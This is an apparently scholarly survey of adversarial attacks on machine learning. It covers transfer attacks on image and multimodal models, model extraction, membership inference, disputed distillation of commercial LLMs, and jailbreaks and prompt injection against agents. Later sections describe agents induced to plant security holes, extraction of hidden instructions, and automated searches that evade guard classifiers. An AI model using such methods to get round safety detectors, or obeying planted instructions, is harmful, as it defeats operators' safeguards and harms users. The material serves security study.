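With the MNIST seed, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the crafted inputs. These results are from 2016, and the researchers had trained all three targets on MNIST digits through their own accounts. The targets got 5 to 8% of unaltered digits wrong, so the attack didn't cause every error in the table. Any wrong digit also counted as a success. As the researchers altered the images more, MetaMind's classifier labelled most of them 4 or 8.

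Papernot and colleagues, like Sethi and Kantardzic, found that an inaccurate surrogate was good enough. Their surrogate built from hand-drawn digits classified only 67% of normal test digits correctly. In a test on traffic signs, inputs crafted on a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as inputs crafted on two surrogates with 71%. In one comparison of nine surrogate designs, the share of altered digits that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%, and removing the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, caused the largest drop. This range qualifies the paper's conclusion that the surrogate's design matters little.

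### How close the boundaries are

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, all trained on MNIST. From each test image, they moved in a straight line in each of three directions until each model's label switched. The directions were towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest image of another class, and random. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image.

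In the adversarial direction, one neural network's decision boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first network's. The attack moved images by up to 5, far enough to cross both boundaries. Training the second network on adversarial examples increased the distance between the boundaries to 0.63, which was still too small to stop the attack from transferring.

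An attacker also has many directions to choose from. A direction is useful if a step along it raises the loss by at least a fraction α of what the same step along the gradient would. As long as the loss is nearly linear, there can be at most 1/α² useful directions perpendicular to one another, or 25 if α is 0.2. For two simple networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, of which an average of 25 also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2.

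Similar boundaries can't fully explain transfer because, as *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out, similarity is symmetric and transfer isn't. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that images crafted on the network ResNet-152 fooled another network, GoogLeNet, 89% of the time, while images crafted on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. According to the 2021 paper, transfer depends on whether one of the target's boundaries separates the original input from the altered one. That is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why the boundary is there.

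One possible reason is that the models have learned the same patterns. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists this among the main explanations of transfer and credits it to Ilyas and colleagues, whose relabelling experiment showed that networks use faint patterns that people don't notice. If two networks rely on the same faint pattern, changing it fools both.

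Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which two models learn different patterns. On the original images of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. Neither pixel alone predicts the digit, so the linear model can't use this clue, but the quadratic model can by multiplying the two values. Both models were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Transfer between easily fooled models therefore isn't inevitable, although it is easy to find in ordinary data.

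### Aligned gradients and simpler surrogates

For small changes, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over. If the attacker moves the input a straight-line distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, then

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × size of the target's gradient × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so cos θ is 1.

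For the two spam filters, the gradients are the weights, (3, 1, −2) and (2, 1, −3). Both have length √14, and the cosine of the angle between them is (6 + 1 + 6)/14 ≈ 0.93. A spammer who knows the deployed filter's weights must move 0.80 from (2, 1, 0) to reach its boundary. A spammer who follows the surrogate's weights must move 0.80/0.93 ≈ 0.86.

The target's gradient limits how well inputs crafted on any surrogate can work. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of 0.3 per pixel, only 1.31% of the transferred images with changes of that size fooled it. Flattening the gradients without moving the decision boundary, as defensive distillation does, is much less useful. Distillation stopped their single-step attack when they computed it on the protected model, but not when they computed it on a surrogate.

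The choice of surrogate also affects how well an attack transfers. Demontis and colleagues trained several types of classifier to distinguish 8s from 9s, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The surrogates learned from different images than the targets, and the attacker made no queries. Attacks crafted on simpler surrogates generally transferred better, even with only a fifth of the training images. A complex model's loss has many small bumps that depend on its training examples, and an attack can stop at a bump that the target doesn't have. A simpler model has a smoother loss, so the attack is more likely to find a direction that works on both models. However, the changes it finds are larger and easier to see.

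Some attacks transfer because of a weakness specific to the target model. In one random forest, a decision tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and as a 9 otherwise. An attack crafted on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's classification from 9 to 8. Random forests were much more robust on Android malware, where the attack could change only a few features and so left many of the trees unaffected.

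Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of five large ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, yet attacks transferred between the networks, which seems to conflict with the formula. The size of the changes may explain this. If the cosine is only 0.1, the attacker has to change the input ten times as much, and the adversarial examples that transferred well changed pixel values by about 23 out of 255 on average (root mean square). The smallest ones changed them by less than 2 and transferred poorly. Over the larger distances, the gradient at the original input is less useful for predicting the model's output, and the position of the decision boundary matters more.

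### Why a chosen label transfers less readily

In the earlier example with three classes, class A scores x, class B scores y and class C scores −x. An attacker who starts at (2, 1) and wants class C has to move just past (0, 0), for instance to (−0.1, −0.05). Suppose the target is identical to this surrogate except that it adds 0.2 to class B's score. At the crafted point, the target scores A at −0.1, B at 0.15 and C at 0.1, so it labels the input B. Both models mislabel the input, but only the surrogate labels it C, as the attacker wanted.

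Liu and colleagues measured this on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and chose target labels unlike the true ones. They also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. The figures in the table are success rates.

| Target | Surrogates | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ImageNet network | one | 61–95% | 0–4% |
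| Another ImageNet network | four | 94–100% | 11–46% |
| Clarifai | one | 57% | 2% |
| Clarifai | four | 76% | 18% |

Clarifai used its own set of labels, so the researchers judged by eye whether an answer was close to the one they wanted. For example, they altered a picture of a pug so that the surrogates classified it as a sea lion, and the labels Clarifai returned for it included "sea seal". Both Clarifai columns count the same images, all crafted for a chosen label.

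To see why the chosen label rarely transferred, the researchers plotted each network's labels on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed a surrogate's gradient and the other a random direction. Near the photograph, the networks' boundaries around the correct label matched well, so an image that crossed the boundary on one network usually crossed it on the others. Further away, the networks gave different labels. No network's plane contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker who searches only along the gradient will probably never reach the label they want.

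Crafting an input on several surrogates, called an ensemble, makes it more likely to work on another model, because a region of inputs that has the chosen label on four networks is more likely to have it on a fifth. The attack maximizes the average probability that the surrogates give to the chosen label. In a plot of a two-dimensional slice of the input space for one such attack, the fifth network also had a region with the chosen label, centred in nearly the same place as the surrogates' regions but much smaller.

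Crafting inputs on an ensemble of models became standard. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) crafted images on four undefended networks that fooled eight defended networks 82% of the time on average, counting any wrong label as a success.

### Transfer to closed image-and-text models

Commercial assistants that accept pictures answer in sentences instead of choosing from a list of labels. Models of this kind commonly begin with a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for the language model to use. Many open models take this part from CLIP, which anyone can download. An attacker can therefore choose a second picture and alter the first so that the surrogate encoders produce similar numbers for both:

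minimize the sum over all surrogates of the distance between encoder(x + δ) and encoder(target picture), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

The attacker then uploads the altered picture with a request such as "Describe this image". The attack succeeds if the answer describes the target picture.

*One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) reports a small demonstration in which GPT-4V identified cats as dogs in images crafted on Florence-2, an open model, but gives no success rate. Tests in 2026 were much larger. For example, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of images, three versions of CLIP as surrogates and 15 target models.

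*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates. Its attack matches the pictures in several of the encoders' late layers instead of only the last one, and favours changes that work equally well on all the surrogates. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, without querying them while crafting the images. Two earlier methods reached 36.2% and 44.0% with the same surrogates, and the lead over the best of all the other methods tested was 11.6 percentage points. The researchers also found that giving the models more reasoning effort was not a reliable defence and could make the attack more effective.

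Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that their attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer methods on both open and closed models. The attack matches small parts of the two pictures as well as the whole, and varies brightness and colour during the search so that the change depends less on any one encoder.

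Published success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In one of its tests, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it scores at least 0.8, a strict threshold. This paper and Nie and colleagues both tested an older method, M-Attack, on three of the same commercial models, using the same surrogates.

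| Target | M-Attack, as reported by Nie and colleagues | M-Attack, threshold of 0.8 | The 2026 paper's own attack, threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 5.7% | 25.5% |

Other differences between the tests may account for part of the gap, but a success rate is hard to interpret without its scoring rule. Under the strict rule, even the newer attack failed on about three-quarters or more of the pictures. A looser rule may count an answer that mentions only part of the target scene. A partial match could be enough to get a picture past a content filter, but not to make an assistant give one exact answer.

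The test in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) is easier for an attacker than forcing a chosen output, because any wrong description counts as a success. GPT-4 checks whether the model's caption still names the main object. Despite the easier test, the paper reports that its defended models withstood an attack crafted on an ensemble of five encoders.

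Transfer also weakens when the target's encoder differs from the surrogates'. In preliminary tests, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) found that an attack with an 82% success rate on a CLIP encoder succeeded 39 to 52% of the time on three other encoders. Against GPT-4o, images crafted on a single model succeeded 13 to 16% of the time, and those crafted on ensembles succeeded 41 to 45% of the time. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found plain transfer less effective against commercial models, so it tested those models only with images crafted on an ensemble and with random variations of the input. Published success rates on closed models therefore often come from attacks that already use the best available methods for improving transfer.

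### What a limit on queries can stop

Limiting queries can slow an attacker who builds a surrogate from the target's labels. But Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 queries for some targets, and they point out that several cooperating users could share the querying. The limit doesn't slow an attacker who downloads the surrogates, as Liu and colleagues and Nie and colleagues did, because that attacker's first query can be the attack itself.

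A low success rate offers limited protection if the attacker can try again with another picture. Under the strict rule, the success rate for GPT-5.4 was 17.7%. At that rate, ten different pictures would produce at least one success about 86% of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attempts probably aren't fully independent, since some requests may be hard to force with any picture. An operator might recognise a query-based attack by its long series of nearly identical inputs, but ten unrelated pictures lack that pattern, and ten uploads are well within ordinary use.

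## How do attacks on confidentiality differ from attacks on integrity?

An integrity attack needs only one input that gets the desired output, so an inaccurate surrogate can be good enough to fool the target. Model extraction, an attack on confidentiality, builds a copy of a model or recovers its parameters from its answers. The copy has to agree with the original on many inputs the attacker never tried, so an inaccurate one would not be enough.

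| | Integrity attack | Model extraction | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | an input that gets a certain output | a copy of the model or its parameters | to know whether a record was in the training data |
| What counts as success | one input that works | agreement over many inputs | correct verdicts on individual records |
| Where the queries go | near the input to disguise | wherever answers reveal most about the model | around the record in question |
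| Who bears the harm | people who rely on the output | the model's owner | the person whom the record describes |

A spammer with one advertisement to send only needs to know where the filter's decision boundary lies near that advertisement, while someone copying the filter also has to learn how it treats everything else. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some classifiers, evasion takes far fewer queries than learning the whole boundary. However, copying can take very few queries if the filter returns scores.

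### Solving for the parameters

Suppose the spam filter returns its score minus the threshold, 3a + b − 2c − 4. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the threshold and sends four messages.

| Message (a, b, c) | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −4 | the threshold is 4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | a sales word adds 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −3 | a link adds 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −6 | a colleague word subtracts 2 |

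The attacker now has the whole filter without having had to search for the boundary, although none of the four messages is a usable advertisement. A linear model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover it.

Many services return a probability instead of a score. Logistic regression converts a score *s* into the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the attacker can recover the score with *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For the message (1, 0, 0), the filter would return 0.269, and ln(0.269/0.731) is −1 again.

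In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method and related ones against two commercial services. They attacked only models that they had trained on public data in their own accounts. In all four cases below, the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | logistic regression | handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
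| Amazon | logistic regression | census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | decision tree | credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | decision tree | survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. In tests on their own computers, the researchers copied two-class logistic regressions in 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so an attacker may be able to spend a few cents copying a model whose owner paid a great deal for labelled records.

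Decision trees needed a different method because their confidence values change in jumps. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and often gives each leaf its own confidence value, which an attacker can use to identify the leaf. Suppose the attacker varies one feature, size, from 0 to 100 while holding the others fixed, and sees the confidence value change at 40 and again at 60. The tree therefore treats sizes between 40 and 60 as a separate case. Repeating this for every feature and every new leaf reveals the tree's rules.

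A neural network with one hidden layer has no such direct solution, so the attacker fits a copy to the probabilities that the target returns. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 parameters, the copy agreed with the target on 98.7% of test data after 2,225 queries and 99.96% after 11,125.

They also tried extracting models from labels alone. Lowd and Meek's search, which measures distances to the decision boundary, took about 2,050 queries on average for the logistic regressions, 50 times as many as solving equations. Another method trains a rough copy, queries the points where the copy is least certain, and retrains it on the answers. With 827 queries on average, it produced copies that agreed with the target on over 99% of the inputs tested. Hiding the confidence values meant the attack needed more queries, but even 2,050 would have cost only about a dollar at Google's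 minimum price.

### Accurate copies and faithful copies

Making a copy more accurate can make it less faithful to the original. Suppose a colleague's harmless message contains two sales words, giving it the features (2, 0, 0). The spam filter scores it 6 and wrongly flags it. A copy that lets the message through is more accurate than the filter, but less faithful to it than a copy that also flags the message.

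Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, connect these standards to the attacker's motive. A thief who wants to use the model without paying for it prefers an accurate copy. An attacker on reconnaissance, who plans to craft adversarial examples or test for membership, wants a faithful one, because the original's mistakes are what the attack will exploit. They distinguish three goals:

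- Task accuracy: the copy gives the right answer as often as possible.
- Fidelity: the copy gives the same answer as the original as often as possible on some chosen distribution of inputs.
- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input.

For many networks, an attacker cannot recover the exact parameters, however many queries they make. Doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it can leave every answer unchanged, so the attacker cannot use the answers to tell the two versions apart.

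To test model theft on a realistic scale, Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The simulated attacker used the classifier to label 1.3 million public ImageNet photographs, then trained copies on those labels. The best copy had the right label among its top five answers 94.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the original and 93.7% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels. The queries improved the copy's accuracy somewhat, but most of that accuracy came from the public photographs.

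An attacker copying a model can use unlabelled data in place of many queries. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attacker had the target model's training pictures without their labels. The attacker asked the target to label 250 of them, then trained a copy on the full set. The copy reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the target. A copy trained only on labelled pictures was less accurate even after 4,000 queries.

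Fidelity is harder to achieve by training. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the exact training data and settings of a target network that classified small pictures of clothes. The copies still agreed on only 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random inputs. Networks start from random weights and see their examples in random order, and this randomness determines many of their outputs on inputs unlike ordinary data. Even when the researchers fixed both the starting weights and the order, agreement on the test pictures rose only to 93.7%, because the hardware's calculations varied slightly from run to run. These figures will differ for other networks. An attacker who needs a functionally equivalent copy has to recover the weights by a method other than training.

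### Reading the weights of a neural network

Many networks consist of neurons that output max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. Such a neuron, called a ReLU, is off while *z* is negative and on when it is positive. The network's output is linear until some neuron switches, and the change of slope at that point gives away the neuron's weights. Suppose a network with two inputs, x and y, computes

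max(0, x + 3y − 6) + 2 · max(0, y − x + 10).

The attacker holds y at 0 and raises x. The output falls by 2 for each unit of x until x reaches 6, and by 1 for each unit after that. Next, the attacker varies y slightly, first with x just below 6 and then with x just above it. The output rises by 2 for each unit of y in the first case and by 5 in the second. The slope has changed by 1 for x and by 3 for y, and these are the weights inside the first neuron. The other neuron contributes equally to the slopes on both sides, so subtracting one from the other cancels its contribution.

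Jagielski and colleagues recovered every neuron of a network with one hidden layer in this way. In general, the slopes give each neuron's weights only up to a common factor. Only the factor's sign matters, and finding it takes an extra step. The attacker can then find the remaining layer by solving a set of linear equations. The method requires raw scores with about 16 significant digits, which few services would return.

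Extraction can't work on every network, because a network's behaviour can be confined to a tiny part of the input space, as with Lowd and Meek's filter that accepts only two messages. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a network with 30 hidden neurons, reading pixels with 256 brightness levels, may take on the order of 10²⁴ queries to extract.

If the model returns only labels, the attacker can look for the same switches in the decision boundary, which consists of flat pieces that bend where a neuron turns on or off. An early method of this kind took exponential computing time and was demonstrated on networks with at most four neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a method whose number of queries and computing time both grow only polynomially.

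*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this holds in general. Some neurons are almost always on, so the attacker hardly ever sees them switch. A single such neuron can stop the attack, and finding an input that turns it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made the extraction several orders of magnitude faster by replacing its slowest calculation, but the attacker still has to observe the switch. That paper tested the attack on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network from the 1990s.

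### One layer of a commercial language model

Language models are far too large for these methods, but their outputs reveal part of their structure. To choose the next token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Its last layer, the embedding projection layer, derives these scores from a much shorter list of hidden numbers.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, u and v, and four tokens have the scores u, v, u + v and u − v. For every prompt the attacker sends, the third score is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. The scores vary in only two independent directions, so the attacker can infer that the list has two numbers. The relations among the scores also determine the layer's weights, except for a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

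Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this layer from commercial models through ordinary paid access.

| OpenAI model | What they recovered | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada | the whole layer; hidden size of 1,024 | under $20 |
| babbage | the whole layer; hidden size of 2,048 | under $20 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | the exact hidden size only | under $2,000 for the whole layer, by their estimate |

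This was the first attack to obtain precise information about the parameters of production language models. But an attacker who has the last layer still can't run the model without the earlier layers, which compute the hidden numbers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) describes the other successes up to then as also being thefts of isolated components, such as the rule by which a model picks a token from its scores.

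### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference can do harm even when the attacker already knows the record. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis.

Models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new inputs, so early tests called a record a member if the model was very confident about it. A service that returns only labels hides its confidence, but the distance to the decision boundary can take its place. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the rule

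x is a member if the distance from x to the boundary is greater than τ,

where τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. The attacker measures the distance with HopSkipJump, the same decision-based attack that evaders use. An evader keeps the crafted input at the end of the search. Someone testing for membership needs only the size of the change and can throw the input away.

Experiments in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) confirmed the premise, since members needed a larger change than non-members before the label switched. A large network can bend its boundary around individual training examples. The spam filter has only four parameters and can't do this, so a letter's distance from the plane is almost no evidence of whether the letter was in the training mail.

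Distance is an imperfect clue even for large networks because it also depends on how easy a record is to classify. A message with five colleague words and nothing else lies 3.7 from the spam filter's boundary whether or not it was in the training data. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) therefore compares each record's distance with those of neighbouring points. The paper also found that HopSkipJump, which starts from a random misclassified image, had missed the shortest distance for more than half the records in earlier tests. Checking every wrong class in the early rounds, then continuing with the nearest one, fixed this for almost all of them.

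A larger objection is that many evaluations measure success by average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, which can make a useless test look better than a dangerous one.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members it identifies | 60% | 2% |
| Share of non-members it wrongly calls members | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| Share of its "member" verdicts that are right, if 1 record in 100 is a member | 1.5% | 17% |

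Test A has the better average, but its result for any one person is almost worthless. Test B finds few members, but its positive results are much more reliable. The label-only attacks looked weak by this stricter standard. According to *OSLO* (2024), they typically need many queries and identify few members when false alarms must be rare. The 2023 paper reports better results by the same measure on two sets of small photographs, so the weakness came partly from how attackers measured distance.

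The choice of non-members can also make a membership test look more accurate than it is. If all the members are texts from before a certain date and all the non-members are later, the test can score well by separating them by topic or vocabulary, without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

### Recovering training data and hidden instructions

Some models contain training records. Kernel logistic regression, for example, stores a set of training examples and computes its output from the input's similarity to them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked such a model with 20 stored digits. They used about 5,000 queries to obtain 50,000 equations, and solving these gave them both the weights and images that revealed individual stored digits.

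Extraction can also reduce the number of queries that other privacy attacks need. In model inversion, the attacker searches for the input that a model considers most typical of a class. With a face recogniser, this can produce a recognisable picture of a person. Running the search for 40 people by querying the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the recogniser with 41,216 queries and then ran the search on their copy. The faces looked the same as those obtained from the original model's parameters.

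A language model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them. An attacker can supply the opening of a document and see whether the model continues it word for word, or generate a large amount of text and search it for memorised passages. Fluent text is not evidence of memorisation, so the attacker needs the original document for comparison or a membership test.

Operators also give language models hidden instructions, placed before the user's text. An attacker may get the model to repeat, summarise or translate them. Here, too, the attacker has to check the answer, because a model can produce plausible instructions that are not the real ones. The answer is more likely to be accurate if several differently phrased requests produce the same wording.

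### The dispute over copying commercial models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that this is not inherently nefarious. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

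According to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this in early 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the letter describes Chinese companies using intermediaries to get round access restrictions, and training methods that had moved beyond collecting the models' reasoning.

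Eleven days later, Anthropic made more detailed allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The requests focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

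In September 2026, Anthropic covered distillation again in a longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report names at least seven Chinese laboratories and gives these figures.

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
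| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, and trained its Qwen models on the results. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek instead passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that some of these exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies. The people harmed may therefore include Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers.

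In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It matched some of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is specific, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

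The US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA made similar accusations on 8 September. MeriTalk reports that their advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

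China's commerce ministry replied that the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* appeared later that month.

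### Is imitation extraction?

In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms. Mint quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who goes further, saying China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models.

Training a student model on Claude's answers doesn't reveal Claude's parameters. The student has its own weights and may have a different design, so the claim about weights is wrong if taken literally. Anthropic itself speaks of extracting capabilities. McGuire's "in effect" refers to economic value, and a rival may gain much of that value without the weights. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rival gained, because it doesn't account for what the student learned from other data. In the experiment with Instagram pictures, the teacher's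 labels improved the student only slightly.

Under Jagielski and colleagues' definitions, distilling a competitor's model is extraction for task accuracy, the least demanding of their three goals. The copier wants a model that writes good code and has no reason to reproduce Claude's mistakes. Some of the alleged conduct doesn't fit even this definition, because the developers used Claude as an assistant and didn't copy its answers. DeepSeek reportedly had Claude grade answers and used the grades to guide the training of its own model, and Alibaba reportedly used Claude to develop training software.

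Whether distillation also violates confidentiality depends on what the copier obtains. Paying customers are supposed to see ordinary answers, so collecting them on a large scale may break the terms of service without exposing a secret. Extracting reasoning that the developer tries to withhold is an attack on confidentiality in the strict sense. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot did this by replaying material between sessions to get round the protections. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This is a weaker case because the resulting text may be useful for training but needn't match the reasoning that produced the answer.

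## What changes when the model writes text or takes actions?

A language model can write any text, so an attacker has far more outputs to choose from than with a classifier, which can give only the labels on its list. A developer can turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as an e-mail account or a program that runs code. At each step, the agent's model writes a command, software executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

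The attacker may want the model to put a false claim in a summary, or to disclose another patient's medical record or the operator's hidden instructions. With an agent, the attacker may also want a tool call, the command that makes the software act. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios built around such calls. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make an e-mail assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline. In another, the attacker tries to get a coding agent to add a security hole to the program it is repairing.

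### The user and the third party

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text where the model will read it. For example, a user may ask an assistant to summarise the day's e-mails, one of which contains the attacker's instructions to the assistant. Both attacks are exploratory because they act only through the model's input.

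| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | the user | someone who can edit what the model reads |
| What the attacker controls | the user's side of the conversation | part of a web page, e-mail, file or tool result |
| What the attacker sees | every answer | often nothing |
| Who bears the harm | the public or the model's owner | usually the user |

Vassilev and colleagues point out that many attacks on language models work because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form.

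Under the NIST taxonomy, an attack violates integrity if it makes a generative system work against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's. Jailbreaks are classed as misuse because they get around the owner's restrictions. A shorter definition in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) helps explain why misuse is a separate category. It describes an integrity violation as causing incorrect output, but a jailbroken model's answer to a forbidden question may be correct. If an integrity attack is any attack that produces an output the attacker chose, however, a jailbreak is one too.

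The attacker's identity doesn't determine which security property an attack violates. A user can violate integrity by getting a company's agent to send harmful commands to the company's database, and a third party can violate confidentiality by planting text that makes an assistant send out the user's files.

### Where the decision boundary still applies

Operators often place a separate classifier before or after the language model. It blocks any text whose score exceeds a threshold, so it has a decision boundary, just as the spam filter does. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a score-based attack on four such detectors, using an automated search that received the detector's score after each attempt. To succeed, a text had to get past the detector and make the agent behind it carry out the attacker's task. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's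 model, the search succeeded in at least 90% of cases against three detectors and in 71% against the fourth.

An operator can move this boundary by changing the threshold. Suppose a detector scores a crafted request at 0.45 and a harmless chemistry question at 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through, 0.4 blocks only the crafted request, and 0.3 blocks both. Anthropic had to make this choice for the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026), the published report on its tests of the model, states that the company is temporarily accepting a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms.

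The language model's own choice between complying and refusing fits the idea only loosely. The model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same request may get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. For an input x, let

p(x) = the probability that the model complies with x.

An attacker doesn't have to reach the rough boundary formed by inputs with p(x) = 0.5. An input with p(x) = 0.05 is well inside the refusing side and still succeeds about once in 20 attempts. If the operator makes the model always pick the most probable token, p(x) is in principle either 0 or 1 and the boundary becomes sharp again, though its position still depends on the rest of the conversation.

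The idea of an output the attacker chose is hardest to apply to open-ended text. Thousands of different summaries can contain the same false claim, and a partial refusal may still reveal some of what the attacker wanted. Someone has to decide which texts count as the chosen output, so whether an attack succeeds depends on that rule as well as on the model. A tool call is easier to classify because a program can check whether the agent sent a particular command.

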